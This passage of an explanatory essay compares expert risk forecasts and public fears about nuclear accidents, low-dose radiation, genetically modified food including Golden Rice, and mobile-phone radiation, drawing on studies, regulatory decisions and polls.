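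The same problem affects other groups. The 174 workers with the highest doses would normally have about 70 cancers between them, and the models predict two or three more. UNSCEAR inferred 16 to 50 extra thyroid cancers among girls exposed before birth or up to the age of five, and judged that researchers could not detect them. Yutaka Hamaoka, of the business faculty at Keio University in Tokyo, highlights this passage in *The novel terminology ‘discernible’ undiscerned Conclusions*. He complains that UNSCEAR's press releases did not explain the term "discernible", and that Japanese newspapers and broadcasters then told the public there would be no health effects. He also disputes some of the science. UNSCEAR itself calculated an 80 percent chance of detecting extra solid cancers among girls who were ten at the time, though it attached several caveats to that result.

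Hamaoka is right about the wording, but the finding still limits how much harm the radiation can have done. If the radiation had raised the rate of leukaemia by even a quarter, the increase would show up in the registers. The evidence is consistent with tens or perhaps hundreds of undetectable cancers, but not with an epidemic. On any of these estimates, the evacuation killed more people than the radiation will.

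### How often reactors melt

Experts also predicted how often such accidents would happen, and those predictions can now be checked. The best-known is in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed. When the study came out, American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and none of their cores had melted. Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count, so they calculated the odds from the failure rates of parts.

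The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree traces the failure of one safety system back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence. If a pipe burst once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling failed one time in 20, the core would melt by that route once in 20,000 years. The team added up the probabilities of thousands of such sequences and estimated the total chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors running, that meant about a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year.

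Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared predictions like this with the actual accident record. By then, the world's reactors had run for between 10,000 and 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents that damaged a core, or five if each of the three Fukushima reactors counts separately. The 1975 estimate implies fewer than one accident over that period. Operators have since added roughly 6,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, bringing the total to about 20,000 and the actual rate to between one accident per 4,000 reactor-years and one per 7,000.

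Meltdowns have been three to five times as common as the study predicted, but three accidents are a small sample. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 8 percent. The study also covered only American water-cooled reactors, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no containment building, the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material. American reactors have had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in over 4,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number was 0.2, and the chance of at least one was about 1 in 5. Rasmussen's team also said their probabilities could be five times too high or too low, which puts the worldwide record near the edge of their range.

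The evidence of overconfidence is stronger for large releases of radioactive material. Safety analysts typically put these at 1 in 100,000 reactor-years or less, so Sornette and colleagues would have expected about 0.1 by 2012, and they counted between two and four. They also examined 99 nuclear accidents and incidents, each of which had killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in damage. The probability that the loss from one event reached some amount S followed a power law:

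Pr(loss ≥ S) = C ÷ S^0.7

Here C is a constant. With an exponent of 0.7, an accident ten times as costly is only about five times rarer, so a few disasters account for most of the total damage. Accidents costing over a billion dollars were about a hundred times more frequent than the risk curves of the 1970s implied. After Chernobyl, the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70 percent, perhaps partly because public alarm forced the industry to spend more on safety, but the chance that an incident would become a disaster did not fall.

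Sornette and colleagues blame the way analysts build their models. A standard safety analysis treats one reactor as a closed system, assumes that its staff take safety seriously, and mostly traces failures along simple chains. At Fukushima, one wave disabled the power supply for several reactors at once. John Holdren had warned in the 1970s that analysts were leaving out failures of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later acknowledged part of the problem in its history of Rasmussen's project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), which concedes that his team presented their low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified.

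In the 1960s a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, made a cruder forecast based only on the short operating record. It concluded that the rate of major accidents was at most one per 500 years of reactor operation. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* notes that this did not reassure anyone, since it allowed for two major accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. The true rate has been between the contractor's upper limit and Rasmussen's estimate.

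Critics of the industry have made forecasts too. *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* (2015) reports a statistical forecast of a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 12 years, and the same chance of one at least as costly as Chernobyl within 27. Eleven of the 12 years have passed without such an accident. If the forecast was right, the chance of this was slightly better than even, so it is very weak evidence against the forecast.

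The experts predicted deaths better than they predicted disruption to people's lives. The *Reactor Safety Study* predicted that the most likely meltdown would kill fewer than one person, which matches Three Mile Island. For a much rarer accident, with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year, it predicted about 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades, too few to notice among the 17,000 a year that the exposed population would have anyway. That makes several thousand in all, similar to the UN's projection for Chernobyl. But the study greatly underestimated the disruption. It gave a 1 in 100,000 chance per reactor-year of an accident that would force people out of 20 square miles, and a maximum of 290 square miles. Two accidents have exceeded the lower figure, and the zone within 30 kilometres of Chernobyl covers about 1,100 square miles.

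Opponents of nuclear power correctly expected a serious accident within their lifetimes, but they overestimated how many people it would kill. Even Greenpeace's estimate of deaths from Chernobyl is below the hundreds of thousands they had feared.

### The dispute over small doses

Estimates of the deaths caused by Chernobyl range from hundreds to tens of thousands, depending mostly on whether researchers apply the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose even when the dose is small. Studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors clearly showed that large doses cause cancer, and nobody disputes this. Scientists disagree about doses of a few millisieverts, comparable to what people receive from natural sources in a year or two. Some think that cells completely repair the minor damage from such doses, so there is a threshold below which radiation does no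 harm. Others think that small doses may do more harm per unit than large ones.

Ritchie and Rosado favour a threshold, partly because cancer rates in Ukraine are not higher close to Chernobyl. *Cancers after Chornobyl* describes a study with a similar result. The study began with 360,700 residents of contaminated regions near Kyiv and Zhytomyr, whose average external dose was 22 millisieverts. There were 450 cases of thyroid cancer, compared with about 348 expected, but no overall excess of solid cancers (those that form tumours, unlike leukaemia).

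This is weaker evidence for a threshold than it seems. The best estimate from studies of nuclear workers, which assumes no threshold, implies that a dose of 22 millisieverts raises cancer rates by a little over 1 percent. In a population with about 27,000 cancers, that is about 300 extra cases, and the total could vary by about that much by chance. The study would therefore probably have found no clear excess whether or not the linear model was right.

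The estimate for workers comes from INWORKS, a study of people in the French, British and American nuclear industries who wore radiation badges at work. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, followed 309,932 of them for an average of 35 years, during which 28,089 died of solid cancers. The researchers compared workers of the same country, sex, age and social class who had received different doses, and fitted a straight line:

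death rate = baseline rate × (1 + 0.52 × dose in grays)

The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body, and for the gamma rays in this study one gray is about one sievert. The slope of 0.52 means that a dose of one gray would raise the death rate from solid cancer by 52 percent. Few workers received close to that much. Those with any recorded dose averaged about 21 milligrays (mGy), which corresponds to an increase of 1 percent.

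To see whether the line held at the bottom, Richardson and colleagues repeated the analysis on smaller ranges of dose:

| Range of total dose | Increase in solid-cancer death rate per gray | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

If doses under 100 mGy were harmless, the values in the second and third rows would be close to zero, and they are not. The slope is, if anything, steeper at low doses. Below 20 mGy, the confidence interval is so wide that the data are consistent with a threshold, a straight line, or a risk higher than a straight line predicts. Most people in the path of the Chernobyl and Fukushima fallout received doses below 20 mGy or only slightly above it.

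The INWORKS researchers had no records of who smoked, so they tested indirectly whether smoking explained the result. Leaving out lung cancer hardly changed the slope (0.46), and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low doses of radiation are not known to cause, showed little connection with dose. Badges were less accurate in the early years, but the slope was steeper among people hired from 1958 onwards. A Russian study of plutonium workers at Mayak found a slope three to four times smaller, for unclear reasons. Even so, INWORKS makes a threshold much above 50 mGy hard to defend, and the linear model remains a reasonable guess below that.

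The dispute affects regulation because the linear model led to the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. If every bit of radiation does some harm, operators should keep doses below the legal limit where they reasonably can. In May 2025 an American executive order declared that both the model and the rule lacked a sound scientific basis, and directed the NRC to reconsider them. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to drop ALARA but keep the linear model and the existing dose limits. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, in the draft, the NRC called the model the most appropriate basis for protection and found no alternative ready for use.

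The NRC complains that operators and inspectors had come to read "as low as reasonably achievable" as "as low as possible", at great expense and for little benefit. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has made the same criticism. Under the proposal, workers could still receive up to 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year, but employers would no longer have to keep reducing doses below that limit. Employers could also reject a protective measure as too expensive, with a suggested threshold of $5,200 per rem avoided. At 0.05 deaths per sievert, this is about $10 million for each death prevented, close to what American agencies usually spend to save a life.

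The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical or practical basis for the change. The NRC's position is at least coherent, since one can believe that every dose carries some risk and still think the last small reduction costs too much. But its announcement also describes the limits as well below the levels associated with known health effects, which is hard to reconcile with INWORKS. A worker at the limit would reach 100 millisieverts in two years, and Richardson and colleagues found extra cancer deaths at doses up to that level.

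### What the alarm cost

Closing a reactor also affects people's health, because other power sources have to replace its electricity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany, which shut about half its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. They used hourly records from power stations to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imports filled most of the gap. They put the cost to society at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier version of their paper estimated about 1,100 of these deaths a year, which over three years is more than Ritchie and Rosado attribute to Chernobyl and Fukushima together.

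As Japan's reactors stopped, utilities imported fossil fuels and electricity became more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that higher prices led people to use less electricity, including for heating, which increased deaths in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with just over a quarter of Japan's population.

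These estimates rest on models of what would otherwise have happened, and fear was not the only reason for the closures. Japan had just had a disaster and needed to check its other plants, and Germany had first decided to give up nuclear power a decade earlier. Still, both studies support the general point behind Andrew Ng's claim that fear of reactors has caused millions of deaths. His number is harder to confirm. At 24.6 deaths per TWh, preventing a million deaths would have meant replacing about 40,600 TWh of coal power, or 42 percent of all the nuclear electricity the world produced up to 2021. For the toll to reach millions, the nuclear industry would have had to be around twice its actual size, or the coal death rate would have to be nearer the newer estimates. Fear, rather than the high cost of building reactors, would also have to be the reason the industry didn't expand further.

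### American opinion in 2026

In March 2026, 46 percent of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 39 percent in 2021 and the highest figure Gallup has recorded (*Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, 2026). Another 26 percent wanted the same emphasis as now, and 25 percent wanted less. Nuclear power was the only one of six energy sources to gain support over those five years. It was also the source on which the parties differed least, with 52 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats wanting more emphasis on it.

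These answers do not measure fear directly, because people may want more nuclear power out of worry about the climate or their electricity bills while still thinking it as dangerous as ever. A question about building a plant in the respondent's own area comes closer. On that question, 53 percent of Americans were opposed (34 percent strongly and 19 percent somewhat) and 45 percent were in favour. That eight-point margin is smaller than in any of Gallup's five polls between 2001 and 2007, when opponents led by 13 to 29 points. Sixty-seven percent of women were opposed, compared with 38 percent of men. Even among people who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power nationally, only 71 percent favoured building a plant near them.

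## Genetically modified food: feeding trials and decades of use

GM food produced the widest gap between scientists and the public in a well-known pair of American surveys from 2014. Funk and Rainie (2015), in *Public and Scientists’ Views on Science and Society*, compared the answers of 2,002 adults, whom the Pew Research Center interviewed by telephone, with those of 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), who replied online. Thirteen questions were the same for both groups, and eight of those have some bearing on danger:

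| Opinion | Public | AAAS scientists |
|---|---|---|
| GM foods are generally safe to eat | 37% | 88% |
| Foods grown with pesticides are generally safe to eat | 28% | 68% |
| The country should build more nuclear power plants | 45% | 65% |
| Childhood vaccines should be compulsory | 68% | 86% |
| Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 50% | 87% |
| The growing world population will be a major problem | 59% | 82% |
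| The country should allow more offshore drilling | 52% | 32% |
| The country should increase its use of fracking | 39% | 31% |

The other five questions covered animal research, which 47 percent of the public and 89 percent of the scientists favoured; human evolution, which 65 and 98 percent accepted; bioengineered fuel, which 68 and 78 percent favoured; and the space programme, on which the groups differed little.

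Scientists were less worried than the public about GM food and pesticides, and more worried about population growth and the climate. The climate question in the table is about causes, but Pew also asked how serious the problem was, and 77 percent of the scientists called it very serious, compared with 33 percent of the public. The scientists were therefore not calm about GM food because they were at ease with modern technology in general. The nuclear question, like Gallup's, does not measure fear directly.

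*GMO Free USA questions the findings of a survey* (2015), on the campaign site GMWatch, fairly objects that Pew never tested what the scientists knew about GM food. AAAS members come from every discipline, so many were answering outside their own field, as the risk experts of 1979 had done. The 88 percent figure shows what scientists in general believe, so the case for safety has to rest on the studies themselves.

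Two-thirds of the public said that scientists lacked a clear understanding of GM food's health effects, according to AgWeb's *Scientists and Consumers Clash over GMO, Climate Change Beliefs*. In the survey behind Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* (2016), only 14 percent of Americans thought that almost all scientists agreed GM food was safe.

Later polls show no clear decline in the worry. The share of Americans who thought GM food was worse for health than other food rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 49 percent in 2018. In 2019 and early 2020 Pew asked people in 20 countries and territories whether GM food was safe, and this time offered "don't know enough" as an answer. In the median country, 48 percent said it was unsafe, 13 percent said it was safe and 37 percent said they didn't know enough. The American figures were 38, 27 and 33 percent. Many people who call GM food unsafe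 when given only two choices may not hold a firm view.

### How scientists test a GM crop

Developers usually test a new crop by comparing it with its closest unmodified relative. *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, calls this principle "substantial equivalence". Developers grow the two plants side by side at several sites and measure dozens of nutrients and natural toxins in each. If a value differs, they check whether it falls within the range of ordinary varieties. They then study the new protein separately, comparing its structure with those of known allergens and toxins and testing how quickly digestive fluids break it down.

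These tests have found a real hazard. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make them a better animal feed. Researchers found that the gene's protein caused reactions in blood and skin tests of people allergic to Brazil nuts, and the company abandoned the crop. Opponents who feared that genetic modification could move an allergen into a new food were right.

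The next step is a feeding study, usually in rats for 90 days. One group eats a diet containing the GM crop, and another eats the same diet with the unmodified version. Researchers weigh the animals, analyse their blood and examine their organs. If they were testing a chemical, they would give some animals hundreds of times the human dose, so that even a weak poison would have a detectable effect. They can't do that with maize, because a rat that eats nothing else becomes malnourished, so in most trials the crop makes up no more than about a third of the diet.

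Small groups limit the method further. If none of n animals develops a particular illness, the highest true rate p that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is given by:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 10 rats, p is 26 percent, and for 50 rats it is about 6 percent. A single trial can therefore rule out a strong poison but not a rare injury. Many trials together are more informative. In 2012 the toxicologist Chelsea Snell and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that lasted longer than 90 days, some for two years, and 12 that followed animals over several generations. They found no sign of a health hazard.

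The animal scientists Alison Van Eenennaam and Amy Young compared American livestock records from before 1996, when GM feed was rare, with records up to 2011, when it was nearly universal. Across more than 100 billion animals, health and growth did not get worse. But nearly all of the animals were chickens slaughtered at six or seven weeks, so the records are of little use for detecting diseases that develop slowly, such as cancer.

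### Disease rates with and without GM food

Americans have eaten GM ingredients since the mid-1990s, while people in Britain and most of western Europe have eaten very little GM food. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, used this difference as a rough natural experiment. Their report, *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), reviewed more than 900 publications and compared disease trends on the two sides of the Atlantic. If GM food caused an illness, its rate should have started to rise in America relative to Europe some time after 1996.

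The committee found no such pattern for cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease, food allergies or autism. Coeliac disease diagnoses began rising in the United States before GM crops arrived, and rose similarly in Britain. Autism diagnoses also rose in both countries. Across these trends, the animal studies and the chemical comparisons, the committee found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

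The National Academies also acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are inherently hard to detect. A small effect can be missed in national averages, because countries differ in smoking, diet and how often doctors test for a disease. A rise of a few percent in a common cancer would probably go unnoticed, as would the cancers predicted around Fukushima. Also, much of the GM food Americans eat is oil, syrup or meat from animals fed GM crops, and these contain little or none of the new protein. Americans' experience is therefore weaker evidence about a crop that people would eat whole every day, such as rice.

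### The Séralini study

The best-known evidence against GM food came from a two-year study of 200 rats, which the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues published in *Food and Chemical Toxicology* in September 2012. Some of the rats ate NK603, a maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup. Others ate NK603 sprayed with Roundup or drank water containing Roundup. Newspapers around the world printed photographs of rats with enormous tumours.

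Séralini's study divided the rats of each sex into ten groups of ten, and only one group of each sex was an untreated control. Two of the ten control females died before the average lifespan, compared with seven of ten in the worst-affected group on GM maize. In a single comparison, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time. With 18 treated groups, some were likely to look bad even if the treatments did nothing. The rats were also from the Sprague-Dawley strain, which often develops tumours in old age without any treatment. The harm did not rise steadily with the dose.

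The European Food Safety Authority rejected the study's conclusions within weeks. In November 2013 the journal retracted the paper against the authors' wishes. Its editor had found no fraud but judged the results inconclusive. Journals normally retract papers for misconduct or serious error. Séralini's supporters pointed out that the journal had recently given an editorial post to a former employee of Monsanto, the maker of both NK603 and Roundup. Another journal republished the paper in 2014. The study's statistics are too weak to show that the maize was harmful, whether or not the retraction was justified.

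The European Commission responded by paying for a better experiment. In the G-TwYST project, researchers fed rats NK603 maize, either sprayed with Roundup or unsprayed, as 11 or 33 percent of their diet for two years. The cancer study used 50 animals of each sex per group. If the maize had raised early deaths from two in ten to seven in ten, about 35 of every 50 rats would have died early instead of 10. In 2019 the researchers reported no adverse effects. A European study of another GM maize, which lasted up to a year, and a six-month French study of both types also found no harm.

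G-TwYST found no harm from the maize, sprayed or unsprayed, but it did not repeat the part of Séralini's experiment in which rats drank Roundup, so its results don't show that the weedkiller is safe at every dose. Its researchers also saw little value in routine feeding trials of new GM crops unless earlier tests gave a specific reason for concern.

### Objections that feeding trials do not answer

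In 2015 the ecologist Angelika Hilbeck and 14 co-authors published a statement titled *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, which more than 300 people had signed. They argued that nobody had run epidemiological studies of people who eat GM food, that some animal studies had raised concerns, and that companies had paid for much of the reassuring research. They also said that each GM crop needs its own assessment, so a general claim that GM food is safe makes no sense.

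The National Academies committee agreed with the last point and warned against sweeping statements about GM crops, but it disagreed about the crops already on sale. A few hundred signatures cannot show how opinion divides in a field, and the Pew survey suggests that the signatories are a small minority. But the gap in the epidemiology is real. Researchers could not easily compare Americans who ate GM food with those who avoided it, because shops did not have to label it. People usually defend labelling as a consumer's right, but it would also have improved the scientific evidence. American law has required disclosure since 2022.

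Weedkillers raise a separate question. Many GM crops tolerate glyphosate, the active ingredient of Roundup, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. American farmers used about nine times as much glyphosate in 2014 as in 1995. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, while American and European regulators concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in normal use. They disagree partly because the agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the regulators assess how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive. The regulators' side also lost some credibility in 2025, when a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, citing evidence that Monsanto employees had helped write the review without acknowledgement.

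Other GM crops make their own insecticide, a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), and have let farmers spray less. How GM crops affect pesticide use thus depends on the crop. A trial of whether the grain is safe to eat cannot show whether the farming practices used to grow it are good.

Opponents also object to who owns the seeds, because companies patent GM varieties and usually forbid farmers to save seed for the next year. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) quotes MASIPAG, a Philippine farmers' network, which fears that corporate seeds will replace traditional ones and trap smallholders in debt. The evidence on incomes is mixed. *Review of studies finds genetically engineered crops are safe* (2016) reports that most farmers who adopted GM crops gained financially, but that expensive seed may put the crops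 out of reach of poorer farmers. ISAAA cites Philippine surveys in which Bt maize raised productivity by an average of 30 percent, although the seed cost about twice as much. The industry's larger promises have held up less well. In Pollack's *Genetically Engineered Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* (2016), Michael Hansen of Consumers Union pointed to the lack of a significant increase in yields and said the crops were no answer to world hunger.

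### What opponents know about genetics

For a 2019 paper, the psychologist Philip Fernbach and four colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested them on general science and genetics. The more extreme their opposition, the lower they scored on the test and the higher they rated their own understanding. Fernbach's team found similar results in France and Germany, and for attitudes to gene therapy, but not for climate change.

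This fits Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food* (2015), which found sizeable differences in views of GM food by education and scientific knowledge. But more than 90 percent of Fernbach's respondents had some objection to GM food, so the extreme group can't explain the whole gap. His test covered genetics and basic science but not weedkillers or patents, so a person could fail it and still have a sound objection to either. The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Overconfidence may make people more extreme, or strong feelings may make them think they have already learned enough.

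### Europe's rules on gene editing

Older GM techniques usually insert a gene from another species at a place in the genome that the scientist does not choose. Newer ones, above all CRISPR, introduced in 2012, can alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the strict law on GM organisms, even when conventional breeding could have produced the same change.

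The European Parliament reversed much of this on 17 June 2026. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the two categories into which the new regulation divides the plants. Category 1 is for plants with limited changes that could have arisen through conventional breeding. Once regulators have verified this, they will treat the plants like conventional ones. Category 2 is for plants with more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* adds that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1. The rules will apply two years after the regulation enters into force.

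The reform leaves the law on older GM crops in place, so it is not an admission that Europe's original caution was a mistake. But it moves the test from how breeders made a plant to what its genome looks like. It excludes herbicide-tolerant plants more because of worries about farming practices than worries about eating the food. Critics object over consumer choice and patents. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports their complaint that the Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) confirms that companies can patent the plants, but promises safeguards to keep them affordable for farmers.

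### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Golden Rice is a GM rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer developed the first version in 1999 to reduce vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children in countries where people live mainly on rice. Some common objections to GM crops hardly apply to it. For example, farmers who earn less than $10,000 a year from the rice pay no royalties, according to *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*.

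Early critics doubted that Golden Rice would work. The Indian activist Vandana Shiva calculated that an adult would have to eat 2.3 kilograms of it a day to get enough vitamin A, according to *Genetically Modified Plants*. The first version contained little beta-carotene, but its successor has up to 23 times as much carotenoid, most of it beta-carotene. *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* estimates that one cooked cup provides 30 to 50 percent of the average vitamin A requirement of a child under five or a pregnant or breastfeeding woman. About 2 million Philippine children under five, or 15.5 percent, lack enough vitamin A.

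In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting of Golden Rice. MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others went to court, and on 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the permits for Golden Rice and for an insect-resistant Bt eggplant. The judges applied the precautionary principle, under which a serious and possibly irreversible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved it. They acknowledged a comprehensive literature showing that GM foods are safe. But the expert witnesses disagreed with one another, and the court decided that "no consensus could be reached" and put the burden of proof on the developers.

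Some of the evidence on the other side was very weak. One doctor testified to seeing more skin disease in villages near Bt maize but conceded that this was not a complete study. If a few dissenting witnesses are enough to establish uncertainty, hardly any technology could pass the test. The judges' concerns about supervision were better supported. An official confirmed that the government was not monitoring Golden Rice for health problems after its release, and the court noted that the permits had no expiry date and sellers did not have to label either crop.

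The ruling also blocked applications for all other GM organisms until the government had improved its procedures, according to *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (Pulta, 2024). The court modified the decision in August 2024 but kept its ban on growing Golden Rice and Bt eggplant commercially. PhilRice, the government institute behind the rice, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. However, Philippine regulators approved another GM rice variety, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026.

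Estimates of the harm from delaying Golden Rice vary widely. *From in planta Function to Vitamin-Rich Food Crops* repeats the claim that the rice could prevent more than 40,000 deaths and save over a million years of healthy life each year. Those numbers match the optimistic scenario in a 2006 study of India by Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim. The rice reduced the harm from vitamin A deficiency by 59 percent in that scenario and by 9 percent in their pessimistic one. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman later estimated that a decade of delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India, roughly what the optimistic scenario implies for a single year.

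Opponents are not responsible for all of the delay. The first version was too weak to be of much use, and breeders had to replace a later one around 2013 because it yielded poorly in field trials. In February 2017 PhilRice applied to run field trials of the version that the Philippines later approved. Objections and regulation can account for some of the four years between that application and the approval, and for the period since the 2024 ruling. Vitamin capsules and fortified food also reach some of the same children, so the rice would not have saved everyone the deficiency harmed.

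The benefit also depends on whether families would buy yellow rice. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Mapúa University in the Philippines linked consumers' acceptance of the rice to how well people communicated about it and how easy consumers thought it would be to buy.

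## Mobile-phone radiation: population studies and animal experiments

Physicists had a reason to doubt that mobile phones cause cancer before anyone had studied large numbers of users. Radio waves deliver their energy in packets called photons, and the energy E of each photon depends only on the frequency f of the wave:

E = h × f

Here h is Planck's constant. At 900 megahertz, a common frequency for phones, a photon carries about 0.0000037 electronvolts. Breaking a chemical bond in DNA takes 3 or 4 electronvolts, about a million times as much. The gamma rays from reactor fallout carry hundreds of thousands of electronvolts each, enough to damage DNA directly. A stronger phone signal contains more photons, but each carries the same energy, so the extra power warms the tissue without breaking its molecules.

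Heating is the one established effect, and safety limits aim to prevent it. Regulators measure exposure by the specific absorption rate, the number of watts each kilogram of the body absorbs. *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026), from Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, explains the limits. International guidelines assume that harm might begin when the whole body absorbs 4 watts per kilogram (W/kg), and the Australian limit for the public is one-fiftieth of that, 0.08 W/kg.

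The argument from photon energy rules out only one route to cancer, the direct breaking of DNA. Some carcinogens work by making cells divide faster or by causing long-lasting inflammation, and radio waves might do the same. Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* that nobody has established how they could do so at doses too low to heat tissue. The American researcher Henry Lai keeps a list of 367 papers on radio waves and oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells. According to *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*, 89 percent of them reported a significant effect. But a count of papers gives weak experiments the same weight as good ones. Karipidis and colleagues cite an analysis of 225 studies of genetic damage in cells, in which the better studies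 found smaller effects and higher doses did not do more damage.

### Studies of phone users

Most of the research on people concerns glioma, a cancer of the brain's supporting cells, and meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the brain's lining. The four best-known large studies are Interphone, the British Million Women Study, COSMOS (a European study that is still running) and a Danish study of phone subscribers. A relative risk of 1 means that phone users developed tumours as often as the comparison group did.

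| Study | Method | Participants | Relative risk (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interphone, 2010 | Interviews with patients and healthy people in 13 countries | 2,708 people with glioma, 2,972 without | Glioma: 0.81 (0.70 to 0.94) |
| Danish cohort, 2006 | Subscriber lists matched with the cancer register | 420,095 subscribers | Brain tumours: 1.0 (0.9 to 1.1) |
| Million Women Study, 2022 | Questionnaires, then 14 years of follow-up | 776,156 women | Brain tumours: 0.97 (0.90 to 1.04) |
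| COSMOS, 2024 | Questionnaires and phone records, then about 7 years of follow-up | 264,574 adults | Glioma, heaviest tenth of callers: 1.07 (0.62 to 1.86) |

Taken literally, the Interphone result means that phones prevent about a fifth of gliomas. A likelier explanation is that the wrong people agreed to take part. *Cellular Phone Use and Risk of Tumors* lists participation rates of 64 percent among the glioma patients and 53 percent among the healthy people. If people without phones were more likely to refuse, the healthy group contained too many phone users. A small imbalance is enough. Suppose that 60 percent of patients and 60 percent of all healthy people used phones, but 65 percent of the healthy people who agreed to an interview did. Interphone's measure of relative risk, the odds ratio, would then be:

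(60 ÷ 40) ÷ (65 ÷ 35) ≈ 0.81

Interphone also produced the best-known evidence of harm. Among the tenth of users with the most call time, over 1,640 hours, the odds ratio for glioma was 1.4. The BMJ equated that call time to about half an hour a day for ten years and noted that the phone industry had paid for part of the study. This evidence has a problem with recall bias. People with a brain tumour have a reason to search their memories for a cause, so they may overestimate their past phone use. *Use of Mobile Phones and Radiofrequency-Emitting Devices in the COSMOS-France Cohort* reports that when researchers checked people's answers against network records, the errors differed between patients and healthy people. In some studies, phones seemed to raise the risk of a tumour on the side of the head where people said they held them and to lower it on the other side. Patients who blamed their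 phones and misremembered which ear they used would produce this pattern.

The Interphone researchers concluded in *Brain tumour risk in relation to mobile telephone use* (2010) that "biases and error prevent a causal interpretation" of the increase. The increase may still have been real. If skewed participation lowered every result by a fifth, it would also have hidden part of any real risk to heavy users. Swedish studies by the oncologist Lennart Hardell and colleagues found larger increases but also relied on patients' memories.

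The Danish researchers avoided this problem by using lists of people who had taken out a phone subscription by 1995. But a subscription is a crude measure of use. In *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk*, Hardell's group objects that the study counted 200,507 people with company phones as non-users, along with everyone who subscribed after 1995. The company phones matter little, because only about 4 percent of Danes had them. If phones raised the risk by 50 percent, counting those people as non-users would have reduced the measured increase to about 47 percent. The later subscribers are a bigger problem, since most Danes had a phone by the early 2000s. If half of the supposed non-users were users with the same risk, a true increase of 50 percent would have been measured as 20 percent.

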